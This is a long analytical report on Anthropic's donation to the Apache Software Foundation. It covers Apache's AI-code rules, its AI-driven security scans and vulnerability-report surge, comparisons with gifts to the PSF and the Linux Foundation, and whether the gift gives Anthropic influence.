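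Some of the initiative's work comes closer to the usual meaning of responsible AI. Sourcelume's records of training data could help outsiders investigate why a model is biased, although this is not the project's stated purpose. The initiative also advises projects to check the European Union's AI Act if they run a public chatbot or publish AI-drafted material for European readers, because the law requires some of them to disclose their use of AI.

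### The rules for AI-written code

Apache had rules for AI-generated contributions before the initiative began. Its *ASF Generative Tooling Guidance*, which dates its advice to June 2023, is still the foundation's authoritative legal text on the subject. Contributors may submit code that AI wrote in whole or in part, and they may use any tool, but they must make sure the result meets certain conditions. Apache declines to publish a list of approved tools.

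The conditions mainly concern copyright. The tool's terms must not restrict the use of its output in ways that conflict with the Open Source Definition, the standard that open source licences must meet. The output must also satisfy at least one of three tests: it is not the kind of material that copyright covers, it contains nobody else's material, or it contains such material with the owner's permission and in line with the licence. Contributors who rely on either of the last two tests need reasonable certainty that the code passes. They can get this by using a tool that flags output resembling its training data or by scanning the code.

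For example, the *Guidelines for AI-assisted Contributions* for Apache Cloudberry, a database, describe a hypothetical contributor who uses a language model to write a new "executor node", a component that performs one step of a database query. The experiment goes well, and the contributor wants to share the code.

The contributor should start with the AI tool's terms. If those terms banned commercial use of the output, Cloudberry could not take the code, because open source licences must allow commercial use. If the terms are acceptable but a scan finds that one function closely matches code from another project, Apache treats the function like any other copied code. The contributor has to identify the source and its licence, and must remove the function unless Apache's policy accepts that licence and the contributor follows its terms.

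Cloudberry expects the contributor to read every line and verify the logic before proposing the change, and it does not accept "the AI wrote it" as an excuse for a bug. When submitting the code, the contributor can name the tool in a "Generated-by" line in the commit message, which stays with the change in the project's history. Apache recommends this line but does not require it. Cloudberry's reviewers still decide whether to accept the executor node, as they would if a person had written it.

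A contributor who uses an AI model to write code may not own the copyright in it. The initiative's draft guide, *AI-generated code in Apache projects*, cites a 2025 US appeals court ruling, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that only humans can be authors under copyright law. If the model wrote a whole component without creative input from the contributor, nobody holds a US copyright in it. If the contributor rewrote half of it, that half can have copyright protection. Apache accepts the code either way. But a licence's conditions generally depend on copyright, so the Apache licence might be unenforceable for the parts that only the model wrote.

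These rules rely heavily on contributors' honesty and care. A scan can find copied code, and human reviewers are better at catching bad code than undisclosed AI use. They have no dependable way to tell whether someone used AI, read the tool's terms or understood every line before submitting it.

So far, the initiative has explained these rules without adding new obligations. In November, its *Best practices* page, which Apache marked as an unofficial draft, listed five guides, on AI-generated code, American copyright law, the EU AI Act, recommended policies and the risks of AI assistants. The guidance had also become less prescriptive. An August draft, *Commit messages for AI-assisted code*, asked contributors to add a second label, "Apache-ai", when AI had played a significant role. The November page does not list that draft, and the current *Policy recommendations* let each PMC decide what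 disclosure, if any, it wants.

According to the June minutes, Christian Grobmeier, the vice president for data privacy, was drafting a recommendation on AI and privacy after several people had asked for clarification. At the same meeting, the director Christopher Schultz agreed to follow up with one project, OpenDAL, about its use of AI-written code. An officer who coordinates such advice could save projects from each working out the answers themselves. But writing guidance with volunteers costs little, and the main rules were almost three years old when Anthropic's gift arrived, so this part of the initiative is weak evidence of what the $1.5 million achieved.

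### Progress towards $10 million

Apache does not appear to have announced another cash donor to the initiative by early December 2026. Its fundraising page in June listed only Anthropic and Alpha-Omega. The October podcast page listed the same two sponsors and mentioned "continued support" from Alpha-Omega without giving a new amount.

The known cash total therefore remained $1.75 million. If Apache had been raising its $10 million evenly over three years, it would have had about $2.2 million after eight months. The shortfall is small, but all of the known money came in at the start. Large donors can take many months to agree terms, and Apache may have unannounced commitments. But there is no public sign yet that Anthropic's gift has attracted the other AI companies that Apache invited to join.

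Apache has had more success with donated services. Khudairi reports that it received in-kind donations, including access to a range of AI models, platforms and tools. The most important addition to the initiative since its launch came from Anthropic, the original main donor, which gave Apache's teams access to its strongest models through Project Glasswing. Anthropic had not promised this access in its April announcement. In August, the teams used one of these models for what the Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes as full security scans of 230 repositories.

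Another offer came from Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company that makes the MiMo models. The June minutes list a "MiMo 100T Token Grant" among the material that Apache's marketing team had approved. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and companies usually charge for their models by the token. The 100 trillion figure refers to a much wider promotion, not to the amount Xiaomi gave Apache.

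Xiaomi launched the promotion on 28 April, offering 100 trillion free tokens to developers who applied. According to CnTechPost's *Xiaomi launches 100 trillion token plan to boost AI agent ecosystem* (2026), it was mainly meant to attract users to the newly released MiMo-V2.5 models. In its *MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement* (2026), Xiaomi reported that it had given out all the tokens by 26 May and that a separate benefit for "members of the Apache Software Foundation" would continue long term.

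Xiaomi's announcement does not give the size of that benefit or make clear whether "members" means formal members or anyone who contributes to Apache. The benefit's value is also hard to estimate because Xiaomi cut its prices by as much as 99% the day after the promotion ended. People apply for the tokens themselves, so the offer helps individual contributors more directly than it helps the foundation. The June minutes do not connect the offer to the Responsible AI Initiative, and it should not count towards the $10 million without better evidence.

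### The conference in Glasgow

In April, Apache promised a dedicated "Responsible AI" track at Community Over Code. The conference took place in Glasgow from 11 to 14 October, and the Apache Software Foundation's *Community Over Code Glasgow 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 168 sessions in 18 tracks. None of the tracks named in the programme, *Community Over Code Glasgow 2026*, was called "Responsible AI".

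The closest tracks were "AI Plumbers" and "Governance and Policy". "AI Plumbers" was about the engineering behind AI systems. In one of its advertised talks, OpenAI engineers were to explain how they had used Codex, their company's coding agent, to rework Airflow so it could handle more than 70,000 tasks. The track fits the initiative's interest in the software underneath AI, but it is not the one Apache had described.

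The initiative did get an informal evening session. The foundation's *Birds of a Feather (BoF) Sessions* page lists a 40-minute "Responsible AI" meeting on 12 October, at the same time as meetings about Cassandra, Lucene and Groovy. Genender and Andrew Musselman also recorded their podcast interview at the conference. Apache had not said in April which year's conference would have the track, so it could still keep the promise at the Community Over Code it plans to hold in North America in 2027.

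Apache had also said that the initiative might pay for scholarships and travel. Its Travel Assistance Committee accepted 24 of 63 applicants for help attending the Glasgow conference, and called the number of applications a record. But the committee had supported people at earlier conferences, and its June report does not mention money from the initiative.

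## What the security records and the August 2026 code scans show

Apache's security team received more than seven times as many vulnerability reports in May 2026 as in December 2025, and it considers AI the likely cause. In August, Apache used one of Anthropic's strongest models to search Apache code for flaws. This search is the largest piece of work Apache has publicly linked to Anthropic's support.

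### The rise in reports

According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Security Team* (2026), which collects the team's monthly reports to the board, Apache received between 66 and 119 vulnerability reports a month in the second half of 2025, with no clear upward trend. The number then rose every month until May 2026, the last month in the collection.

| Month | New reports | Open issues at the end of the month | Issues closed (estimate) |
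|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 98 | 297 | 69 |
| January 2026 | 160 | 359 | 98 |
| February 2026 | 200 | 440 | 119 |
| March 2026 | 386 | 629 | 197 |
| April 2026 | 515 | 856 | 288 |
| May 2026 | 739 | 1,139 | 456 |

Each estimate in the last column is the number of issues open at the start of the month, plus the new reports, minus the issues still open at the end. The estimates are rough because one report can describe several issues, but they suggest that Apache closed more than four times as many issues in May as in January and that its backlog still grew.

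The median age of an open issue fell from 105 days at the start of January to 44 at the start of May. Many new reports arriving at once lower the median even if nobody closes anything, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean faster work. During May the median rose to 51 days despite the largest intake so far, which suggests that issues from earlier in the spring were piling up.

The reports were also spread unevenly across projects and months. In its May report to the board, Apache HTTP Server (2026) described an "extraordinary surge" in reported vulnerabilities since February. The project received nine reports in February and 47 in May. Iceberg went from none in April to 44 in May, while Logging Services, which makes Log4j, had 40 in March and two in April. A volunteer committee that rarely hears from the security team can suddenly have dozens of reports to investigate.

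Maintainers on some committees were short of time before the surge, and AI made the shortage worse. In December 2025, the Apache Software Foundation warned its board that Spark had a backlog of reports to sort and that the committee for Thrift, which helps programs in different languages communicate, did not seem to have time to sort its own.

In its report for February, the security team first named AI as the likely cause of the increase. The Apache Software Foundation's annual report says that since January it has received a significant number of reports from people who used AI to find the issue or write it up. The foundation gives no count, so the team's judgement is the main evidence that AI caused the increase. The increase began before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and most of the people sending reports would not have had access to that model, so publicly available models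 were probably enough to cause it.

### How many of the reports are real

In FY2026 the security team received over 41,000 emails. After removing spam and grouping the remaining messages, the Apache Software Foundation counted 2,788 threads, almost three times as many as the year before. A third were not about vulnerabilities in Apache projects' software. For instance, 456 came from people who had found the Apache licence on a device, often an Android phone, and did not know why it was there. The remaining 1,862 threads reported possible vulnerabilities in 166 projects.

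In the same year, Apache published 336 CVE records, which are public, numbered entries for confirmed vulnerabilities. That number is 18% of the number of reports (1,862), but this ratio doesn't show what share of the reports were valid.

The main problem is timing. If someone reports a flaw in April 2026 and the project releases a fix in June, the report counts towards FY2026 and the CVE record towards FY2027. In an ordinary year, records for flaws reported the year before would roughly offset this. They could not in FY2026, because about 900 reports, nearly half the year's total, came in March and April. At the end of the year, Apache had 651 issues still in triage (sorting reports and checking whether they are valid) and another 230 that projects had confirmed but not yet resolved.

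Reports and records also don't match one to one. Several people may report the same flaw, which gets a single record, and one report may lead to several records. A project's own developers can also find flaws that no outsider reported. The share of valid reports could therefore be higher or lower than 18%. Apache said it would take some months to know how many of the AI-assisted reports were real.

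The Apache Software Foundation says that researchers using AI found a flaw in ActiveMQ, its message-passing software, that the US cybersecurity agency CISA later added to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. Because some reports produced with AI identify real flaws, Apache can't ignore every report that looks AI-written. Someone has to read them, and a weak report can take as long to check as a good one.

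### How Apache handled the load

The security team told the board in March that it was budgeting for the higher volume in the next year. It had taken on a new part-time contractor on 1 March, about a month before Apache received Anthropic's $1.5 million. The Apache Software Foundation later called the hire a great help. Because of this timing, the hire is weak evidence of what the gift achieved, although the gift may make it easier to keep paying the contractor.

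In May the team began sampling large batches because new senders were submitting many reports at once, most of which looked invalid. Apache now asks such a sender to choose a few of the most severe and convincing reports, checks those, and then decides what to do with the rest. It held back 33 reports this way that month.

Sampling works better for rejecting a batch than for accepting one. If a sender's best five reports are all wrong, the other 40 are unlikely to be worth much. But the other 40 could still be poor when the best five are right, because the sender chose the sample. The unread reports may also contain a real flaw, particularly if the sender is bad at judging which ones matter.

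Apache also decided in April to leave huntr, an outside bug bounty programme. Such programmes pay people who find flaws, which can attract skilled researchers, but they also encourage people to send many weak reports when a model can write a plausible one in minutes. New reports rose again in May, so leaving huntr did not quickly reverse the trend.

Other changes were meant to stop reports from getting lost. The Apache Software Foundation treats its email archive as the authoritative record of security reports, but admits that it is easy to lose track of threads that still need attention. In May it introduced an early version of a dashboard that shows each PMC its open reports. The foundation advises committees with many reports to sort them more aggressively and release fixes more often. If that is not enough, it suggests a private issue tracker or an agent-based workflow built on Magpie,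 the new Apache project for AI-assisted maintenance.

The security team was also taking its first steps towards using AI agents for triage. None of these measures gives project maintainers much more time to write and release fixes.

### Why Apache ran its own scans

The Apache Software Foundation published its account of the August scans on 3 September. Its security and tooling teams, which wrote the account jointly, trace the work to two events.

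People from Alpha-Omega had scanned two Apache projects with a Mythos model and given the results to Apache's security team. The team had seen automated security analysis before, but found these results unusually specific and well reasoned. Meanwhile, AI-written reports from strangers kept arriving, and even the good ones took up maintainers' time.

The Apache Software Foundation concluded that if others were going to analyze its code with AI anyway, it should run the analysis itself, together with its projects. It could then give the model information that outsiders lacked and agree with each project beforehand on what counted as a flaw.

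This argument is reasonable, but Apache's own scans do not stop others from sending reports. The scans help if projects fix the flaws before outsiders find them, because later reports of the same flaws are then easy to close. Otherwise, maintainers have to deal with Apache's findings as well as everyone else's.

### How projects prepared

Apache asked interested projects to prepare a threat model, a written account of what a project trusts, what it must protect and what is out of scope. The security team had been helping projects with similar documents for months, but only a few at a time: Hudi in December, NuttX in January, and Arrow, DevLake and POI in February. Seventy-five PMCs, representing about a quarter of Apache's projects, signed up for the scans. Together they had more than 180 code repositories.

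Suppose a project makes a tool that runs programs written by its users. A scanner with no other information might report that users can run any code they like, which is what the tool is for. In its threat model, the project would explain that it trusts logged-in users to run code, that the tool must keep everyone else out, and that whoever installs it is responsible for protecting the machine. The scan can then focus on whether a stranger could get in.

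Alpha-Omega contributed a "skill" for this work, a reusable set of instructions for an AI agent. According to the Apache Software Foundation, the security team used it to create threat models from a template and to check and complete projects' existing ones. The team then reviewed every model before using it, to make sure it was correct and matched the code. An incorrect model might, for example, list a function as reachable only by administrators when the code lets anyone reach it.

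This review matters because a threat model can screen out real flaws as well as false alarms. If a project wrongly declares a flaw out of scope, a scan that follows the threat model will probably pass over it, though an outside researcher who has never read the document might find it.

### The three days in August

As a participant in Project Glasswing, the Apache Software Foundation used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to scan 230 repositories over three days. That is up to 50 more than the number of projects it says signed up. More projects may have joined later, or Apache may have scanned some repositories without a reviewed threat model, although it says that each scan was based on one.

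Apache started a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for each repository and ran many sessions in parallel. A harness managed the sessions, giving the model files and tools and taking it through the steps of each task. Glasswing supplied this software, and Apache did not customise it. Apache began the scans with a series of simple prompts and had its full set of results after two batches.

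Most of the preparation therefore went into the threat models rather than the scanning software. Other organisations with access to the same model and harness could probably repeat the scanning fairly easily, but would find it harder to get dozens of volunteer committees to describe what their software is supposed to protect.

Each finding came with a draft patch, a proposed code change to fix the flaw. Apache says the patches were "separately reviewed", but does not say whether people or another AI model reviewed them. Maintainers would need to check a patch more carefully if no person had read it.

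Apache first sent each project's sensitive findings to its private mailing list. The project's PMC then decided whether each finding was right, what it meant for the code and when to fix it, as it would with a report from anyone else.

Apache ordered the findings by how soon a maintainer should deal with them, taking into account how people use the software. For volunteers with little time, this order may be as useful as the findings themselves. For example, Apache's list would put a moderate flaw in a function that every installation exposes to the internet above a severe flaw in a function that no program calls.

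### Apache's own audit pipeline

Apache also has a security scanner that does not depend on Glasswing. Apache's tooling team began running it in early 2026, before Anthropic's gift, to check the release platform, Apache Trusted Releases. This work produced the platform audit that was reported to the board in April.

The scanner compares code with the Application Security Verification Standard, a public list of security requirements from the software security nonprofit OWASP. *Security Audit Tooling*, an early plan by the Apache Software Foundation, divides the standard into three levels. The most urgent requirements make up about 20% of it, defences against less common threats about 50%, and the strictest requirements about 30%. When it wrote the plan, Apache was still deciding what to build itself and what to take from others. It had applied to try Aardvark, a security tool from OpenAI,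 and was considering an Alpha-Omega tool then being tested with the search project Solr.

The team built the scanner on Gofannon, its workbench for AI agents. The scanner uses three tiers of models so that Apache doesn't have to pay for the strongest one at every step. A light model filters large amounts of material, a medium one lists what the code contains, and a heavy one does the analysis that needs careful reasoning.

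For a requirement about storing passwords, for example, the light model could discard the thousands of files unrelated to passwords. The medium model could list the places where the program receives, stores or compares passwords. The heavy model would then only need to check whether those few places meet the requirement.

Apache can change the model at any tier without changing the rest of the system, and it gives two example combinations. One uses three of Anthropic's commercial models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The other uses Mythos for the hardest work, and Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen for the lighter tiers. Apache can run Gemma and Qwen on computers it controls, so it doesn't have to pay a model company for every token in the high-volume steps.

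At a meeting in May, Andrew Musselman of the tooling team demonstrated the scanner on STeVe, Apache's online voting software. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Inside Infra May 2026* (2026), it checked the code in more than 350 ways and listed over 300 issues, in order of severity, for people to review. Some of these may not be exploitable, since code can fall short of a requirement without giving an attacker a way in. If one project can produce 300 issues, scanning every Apache project this way could easily create more review work than the many outside reports do.

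The tooling team found that extra information helped here too. False positives fell "drastically" when the Apache Software Foundation told the models about a project's design decisions, coding standards and deployment, though it gives no figures. The team also ran the audit pipeline and the Glasswing scans on the same repositories and used the comparison to tune the Glasswing scans. It has not published the comparison, which would have helped other open source projects decide whether they need a model like Mythos or can use cheaper ones.

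### What the scans achieved

The Apache Software Foundation gives one measured result, that scanning with a reviewed threat model cost roughly one-fifth less than scanning without one. If every repository cost the same to scan, the budget for 184 repositories without threat models would cover all 230 with them.

Apache attributes the difference to the model focusing on the most important parts of the software and not having to work out design decisions that the project had already documented. This is plausible, but Apache does not say how many repositories it compared or whether it scanned the same ones both ways. If it compared different repositories, their size or complexity could explain some of the difference.

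The saving also excludes the labour of writing and reviewing the threat models. If a committee spends several days on one, that labour may well outweigh the saving from a single scan. The effort looks more worthwhile over time, because the project can reuse the threat model for later scans and for judging outside reports.

The cheaper scans with threat models are an improvement only if they still find the flaws that matter. Apache does not say whether the scans without threat models found any real flaws that these missed. It does say that the threat models saved maintainers time by excluding findings that the project considered out of scope. They did not exclude all such findings, since Apache plans extra reviews to remove more of them.

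Apache says that the quality of the findings held up, with few false positives, and that some of the vulnerabilities were critical. It does not appear to have published the number of findings, the share that projects have fixed, the false-positive rate or the total cost by early December, and no independent evaluation of the scans seems to exist.

Apache also published its claim about false positives early, no more than about a month after the scans, while it was still sharing the findings with the projects. Many of the project committees, which know the code best, had probably not finished checking their findings. The claim may therefore rest mostly on the judgement of the teams that ran the scans.

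Without the number of findings, it is hard to tell whether the scans helped or burdened maintainers. Five findings in each repository would make 1,150, about as many as all the issues Apache had open at the start of June. The draft patches would save some work, but maintainers would still have to check each change, test it and vote on a release. Anthropic had already described this bottleneck for Glasswing as a whole. The August scans showed that Apache could search a lot of code quickly, but it is not yet publicly known whether its projects can fix what the scans found.

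### What Anthropic's money paid for

The Apache Software Foundation begins its account by saying that "a recent donation by Anthropic" made the work possible, probably meaning the $1.5 million. At the end, it thanks Anthropic for the Glasswing collaboration and "donated capacity", meaning use of the model. It does not say what the cash paid for.

Apache's $1.5 million was separate from Project Glasswing's usage credits from the start. The Linux Foundation listed them separately in its account of the programme, so Apache probably did not spend its cash on running Mythos 5. The donated capacity has no published value, and it would be wrong to subtract it from the $1.5 million or to count it as something the money bought.

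The cash could have paid for people's time or for the models that run Apache's own audit pipeline. But Apache already employed people in both teams before the gift, and volunteers wrote most of the threat models with help from the security team and a tool from Alpha-Omega. To run the August scans as it did, Apache needed Anthropic to give it access to Mythos 5, but it probably did not need the $1.5 million. The gift may have helped build the relationship that led to that access, but Anthropic also admitted many organisations to Glasswing without having donated to them.

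The cash could matter more for what Apache plans next. The Apache Software Foundation wants projects to choose and start their own scans, using a token budget that the foundation manages. It also wants later scans to build on earlier results, so that it doesn't pay to re-examine unchanged code. It hopes to use the same methods to review reports from outsiders. Regular scanning would turn a three-day effort with donated capacity into a continuing expense. In FY2026, the foundation spent $1,268 on its security team, excluding pay, so even a modest bill for AI models would be new to that budget.

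The size of that bill is hard to predict. The Apache Software Foundation's record of the May meeting where Musselman demonstrated the audit tool says that another participant, Bob Thomson, argued that AI was not yet profitable and that its price would therefore have to rise massively. Three weeks later, however, Xiaomi cut its prices steeply. Apache can use cheaper models for the simpler steps of its own pipeline, but it has not shown how well they would do the work it gave Mythos 5 in August.

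## How the gift compares with others, and the question of donor influence

Anthropic announced two other donations to open source organisations in the three months before the Apache gift. In January 2026 it promised the same sum, $1.5 million, to the Python Software Foundation (PSF), the nonprofit behind the Python programming language. In March it joined six other donors in a $12.5 million grant pool at the Linux Foundation.

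### The Python gift

Anthropic is also giving the Python Software Foundation (PSF) $1.5 million, over two years. The PSF said on its forum that the money was mainly for security, including protection for users of the Python Package Index (PyPI), the site from which programmers download Python software. Attackers try to slip malicious packages onto the site or take over legitimate ones. The gift would also support the PSF's general work, such as running PyPI, community grants and the Developer in Residence programme, which pays people to work on Python itself. Apache does not pay for development, so its gift can't be used that way.

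Simon Willison (2025), a programmer on the PSF's board, put its annual budget at under $6 million. Anthropic's gift to the PSF, at $750,000 a year, equals at least an eighth of that. The PSF had just turned down a $1.5 million security grant from the US National Science Foundation because the government had added a condition against programmes that promote diversity, equity and inclusion (Willison, 2025). Willison (2026) called Anthropic's gift "outstanding news", especially after that decision.

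The PSF has reported plenty of security work since January, but its board minutes up to June name other funders and do not attribute any of the work to Anthropic's money. The Python Software Foundation's *PSF Meeting Minutes for Feb. 11, 2026* (2026) credit the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder, with funding a project to link PyPI accounts to accounts on other sites. The agency also paid for an outside audit of PyPI's code, according to the Python Software Foundation's *PSF Meeting Minutes for March 11, 2026* (2026). Alpha-Omega, the other donor to Apache's initiative, pays for both of the PSF's security specialists, according to the Python Software Foundation's *Everything Security at PyCon US 2026* (2026).

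One of those specialists, Mike Fiedler, works on the system that blocks suspicious packages before anyone has reviewed them by hand. The Python Software Foundation's March minutes report that the system blocked 56% of reported packages in February, and the foundation's *PSF Meeting Minutes for June 10, 2026* (2026) give a figure of 74% for May. Anthropic's gift was for this kind of work, but Alpha-Omega was paying Fiedler to do it.

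In March, two months after the announcement, the PSF's board noted that it should keep seeking funding for its malware work. By June the PSF was hiring an infrastructure engineer and someone to improve PyPI's finances. Anthropic's gift may have made those posts affordable, but the minutes do not show who will pay for them.

### The Linux Foundation pool

On 17 March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. These seven donors belong to five corporate groups, because Microsoft owns GitHub and Google DeepMind is part of Google. The announcement gives neither the length of the grants nor the amount from each donor.

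The pool is meant to help maintainers cope with the number of security findings that automated systems now produce. At a session for maintainers at the PSF's conference in May, people said that handling vulnerabilities used to take about 20% of their time on a project and now took almost all of it. This evidence is anecdotal, since only a handful of maintainers were there, but it matches what Apache's security team has seen. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, warned in the announcement that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams.

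The pool finances Alpha-Omega, which manages the money together with OpenSSF. Three weeks after the announcement, Alpha-Omega gave $250,000 to Apache's Responsible AI Initiative. The Linux Foundation lists the pool's seven donors and the bank Citi as Alpha-Omega's backers. Some of the $250,000 may therefore also have come from Anthropic, and most or all of the initiative's $1.75 million in seed money probably came directly or indirectly from AI and cloud companies.

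This does not make Alpha-Omega's donation suspicious. By March, Alpha-Omega had made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million in total, or very roughly $300,000 each, so its gift to Apache was an ordinary size. But the donation isn't good evidence that Apache has support from outside the AI industry.

The $12.5 million pool may also overlap with the $2.5 million that Anthropic announced for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF in April, as part of Project Glasswing. AWS said it was putting an additional $2.5 million into Alpha-Omega, and five corporate groups giving that amount each would make $12.5 million. This could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, Anthropic announced the same $2.5 million twice, and its gifts to the three foundations total $5.5 million.

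Since March, Alpha-Omega has reported security audits of vLLM, which runs language models on servers, and of Mbed TLS, an encryption library. It has also helped pay for a new engineer at the Rust Foundation. It supported similar work before the pool existed, and its news page does not link any of these projects to the pool.

| | Python Software Foundation | Linux Foundation pool | Apache |
|---|---|---|---|
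| Announced | January 2026 | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Amount | $1.5 million | $12.5 million from seven donors | $1.5 million |
| Term | Two years | Not stated | One payment |
| Stated purpose | Security first, plus general work | Help for maintainers with AI-generated security findings | Infrastructure, then the Responsible AI Initiative |
| Reported since | Security work, but none attributed to the gift | Audits and a new post, but none attributed to the pool | AI scans of 230 repositories, mainly with separately donated capacity |

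None of the three recipients has published an account of how it spent Anthropic's cash, so Apache is not unusually secretive. A gift that supports work an organisation already does is hard to trace, and Anthropic does not seem to have asked any of them to publish an account.

### What the gift cost Anthropic

On 6 April, the day before the Apache announcement, Anthropic (2026) said its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Companies usually calculate run-rate revenue by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026), so the figure reflects how fast money was coming in that spring rather than how much Anthropic had earned over a year.

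At that rate, $1.5 million was 0.005% of Anthropic's annual revenue, or about 26 minutes' worth. The same amount would cover about seven months of Apache's spending. Anthropic had more than 1,000 business customers each spending over $1 million a year, so a year's spending by any two of them would exceed the gift.

Despite its revenue, Anthropic may have had thin margins or a loss, because it was spending heavily. In the same announcement, it described its largest commitment yet to buy computing power. Even so, $1.5 million is a very small amount for a company of this size, so the sum is weak evidence of how much Anthropic values Apache's software.

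### Why Anthropic gave the money

Anthropic's explanation is that AI depends on open source software and, as It's FOSS summarises it, someone has to fund that software. The choice of recipients fits this explanation. *After Rejecting US Government's Aid Over DEI*, an It's FOSS article about the Python gift, points out that most machine learning frameworks rely heavily on Python, and Anthropic asks for experience with Apache Spark in its job advertisements.

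The amounts fit the idea of repayment less well. Anthropic gave $1.5 million each to two foundations with different budgets and roles in its work, so the figure looks more like a round number from a donations budget than an estimate of what it owed either of them. Repayment also doesn't explain why the gifts all came in early 2026, since Anthropic had presumably been using the software for years.

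Security explains the timing better. Anthropic counted the Apache donation as part of Project Glasswing, and its chief information security officer, Vitaly Gudanets, spoke for the company about the Linux Foundation pool and the Apache gift. AI companies are also exposed to attacks on open source software. According to the Python Software Foundation's *PSF Meeting Minutes for April 8, 2026* (2026), someone used a stolen token in March to publish two malicious versions of litellm, a Python package that lets programs call AI models from different companies.

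Anthropic also had a reputation to protect, because its models were about to give maintainers more flaws to fix. Stormy Peters of AWS said of the pool that the advanced models that create these challenges could also solve them, through better tooling. The donors are helping to pay to fix a problem that their products made worse, and they would like maintainers to use those products to fix it. That is self-interested, but maintainers could still benefit if the tools work.

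FOSS Force asked whether Anthropic was buying goodwill but gave no definite answer. The US defence department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in their dispute over military uses of Claude, and Anthropic had sued. Users were reportedly leaving competing products for Claude. FOSS Force expected the donation to add to this support, particularly in the technology industry, which relies on open source.

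Programmers had already argued about the same charge in January, in a discussion thread by pauloxnet, *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*. One asked whether the Python gift was "foss-washing", since Anthropic had just annoyed some of its users by enforcing a rule more strictly. Others replied that a $1.5 million donation takes weeks or months to arrange.

That reply is weaker for the Apache gift, because the dispute with the defence department was already public. But Anthropic had made a similar gift in January and joined the pool in March, so the Apache donation looks more like part of a series than a response to one controversy. Companies also gain goodwill from any popular donation, whatever their reason for giving, so goodwill is poor evidence of motive. Security is the motive with the most evidence, though Anthropic may well have wanted good publicity too.

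Another complaint is that the gifts are too small. A commenter in pauloxnet's thread said AI companies should invest much more in Python, given how important it is to them. On the PSF's forum, someone replied to the announcement by dividing 1.5 million by three numbers, the smallest of which was 30 billion. It's FOSS was more concerned about who receives the money, because large donations tend to go to well-established foundations while smaller projects that are just as important struggle. Apache does share its services among about 300 projects, many of them small, but a maintainer who belongs to no foundation gets nothing from this gift.

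A bigger gift would create a different problem because, as another commenter in the thread pointed out, a donor larger than all the others has outsized influence. A $15 million gift would still have been a tiny share of Anthropic's revenue, but it would have covered almost six years of Apache's spending at the FY2026 level. Critics who want AI companies to pay more and foundations to stay independent need more donors as well as larger gifts.

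### Whether the gift gives Anthropic influence over Apache

A donor that supplies 39% of a year's revenue is important to Apache, and organisations try not to displease important donors. Apache's decisions could therefore favour Anthropic's interests even if Anthropic asks for nothing and nobody intends it.

The gift matters to Apache, though less than the 39% figure suggests. It was a single payment, and Apache would have lost only about $50,000 that year without it. Anthropic can't threaten to withdraw money it has already paid. It may have more leverage at the PSF if it is paying that gift in instalments.

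Apache may hope for another gift, however. It launched the initiative with most of the $10 million still to raise, has apparently announced no other large cash donor since, and planned to spend more than its ordinary income in FY2027. The possibility of future money, rather than the $1.5 million it already has, therefore gives Apache a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

It is harder to know whether Apache would let this affect its decisions. There is no known case of Apache giving in to Anthropic or refusing it. The closest comparison is the PSF, whose experience shows that an open source foundation can turn down $1.5 million when it dislikes the terms. But the PSF was rejecting a written condition. A vague sense that a donor would prefer one decision to another is harder to notice, let alone refuse. A committee might choose a tool or soften a criticism to suit a donor without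 recording that reason or even being aware of it.

Apache's structure limits what such deference could achieve. Sponsors get no vote, and individual members elect the board, so the gift does not come with a board seat. At the Linux Foundation, by contrast, companies at the top membership level can appoint a board member, according to FOSS Force. The gift makes up a much larger share of Apache's money than it would of the Linux Foundation's. FOSS Force puts the Linux Foundation's budget at around $300 million, and $1.5 million would be only 0.5% of that.

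Anthropic has even less control over code. If it wanted Kafka to work better with Claude, it would have to persuade Kafka's PMC, just as a company that had given nothing would. Neither the foundation's officers nor the initiative's non-binding guidance could force the committee to accept the change. Committee members who work for Anthropic's competitors could object, and would probably notice if the change helped only one company.

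The board does control shared services and can set policy on AI, so donor influence would be more likely there. AI companies benefit when projects readily accept AI-written code, but Apache's main rules on such code predate the gift. The initiative's drafts later relaxed their advice on disclosing AI use, which an AI company might welcome. However, there is no sign that Anthropic was involved, and Apache leaves most decisions to PMCs anyway.

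### Which AI tools become a habit

Anthropic has a better chance of influencing which AI tools Apache's maintainers use. The August scans, the largest Apache has reported, ran on Anthropic's model and coding agent, using capacity that Anthropic donated. Project Glasswing as a whole offered up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, compared with $4 million in cash donations.

This kind of influence can come from familiarity with a model, even if nobody defers to the donor. Suppose a PMC spends a few months reviewing findings from one model. Its members learn which mistakes the model tends to make, write instructions that suit it, and set up scripts and accounts. Another model may be just as good, but switching would take time that volunteers don't have. Many committers also work for software companies and might recommend the tool they know when their employer is choosing one.

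Seth Larson, a security specialist at the PSF, is a small example of someone working this way. In May Larson began scanning Python repositories with a tool called Scrutineer and a paid Claude subscription, and found a few issues but "nothing major or exciting". Larson asked for instructions on using Scrutineer with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and also used Claude to test a new security policy on existing reports. This shouldn't be credited to Anthropic's gift, because Alpha-Omega pays for Larson's post and many programmers use Claude without any donation. It suggests that maintainers could come to use Claude habitually even if Anthropic gave nothing.

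Apache has left itself able to switch to other AI models and software. Its own audit pipeline lets it change the model at each step. Threat models are ordinary documents, so projects can give them to any company's AI model. Apache also did not customise the Glasswing software, so it would have little to rebuild if it switched to something else.

Still, both of Apache's example set-ups for its pipeline use an Anthropic model for the hardest analysis. The ability to switch to another company's model won't matter much if nobody tests the alternatives. Apache could run several companies' strongest models on the same repositories to find out how much it depends on Anthropic, and publish the results.

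The question will become more practical if Apache gives projects a token budget for their own scans, as it hopes to. Projects that got used to Anthropic's models when they were free might choose to keep using them once Apache has to pay. Some of Anthropic's donation could then return to it as revenue. That wouldn't be improper if its models were the best value, but Apache would have to compare them with others to know.

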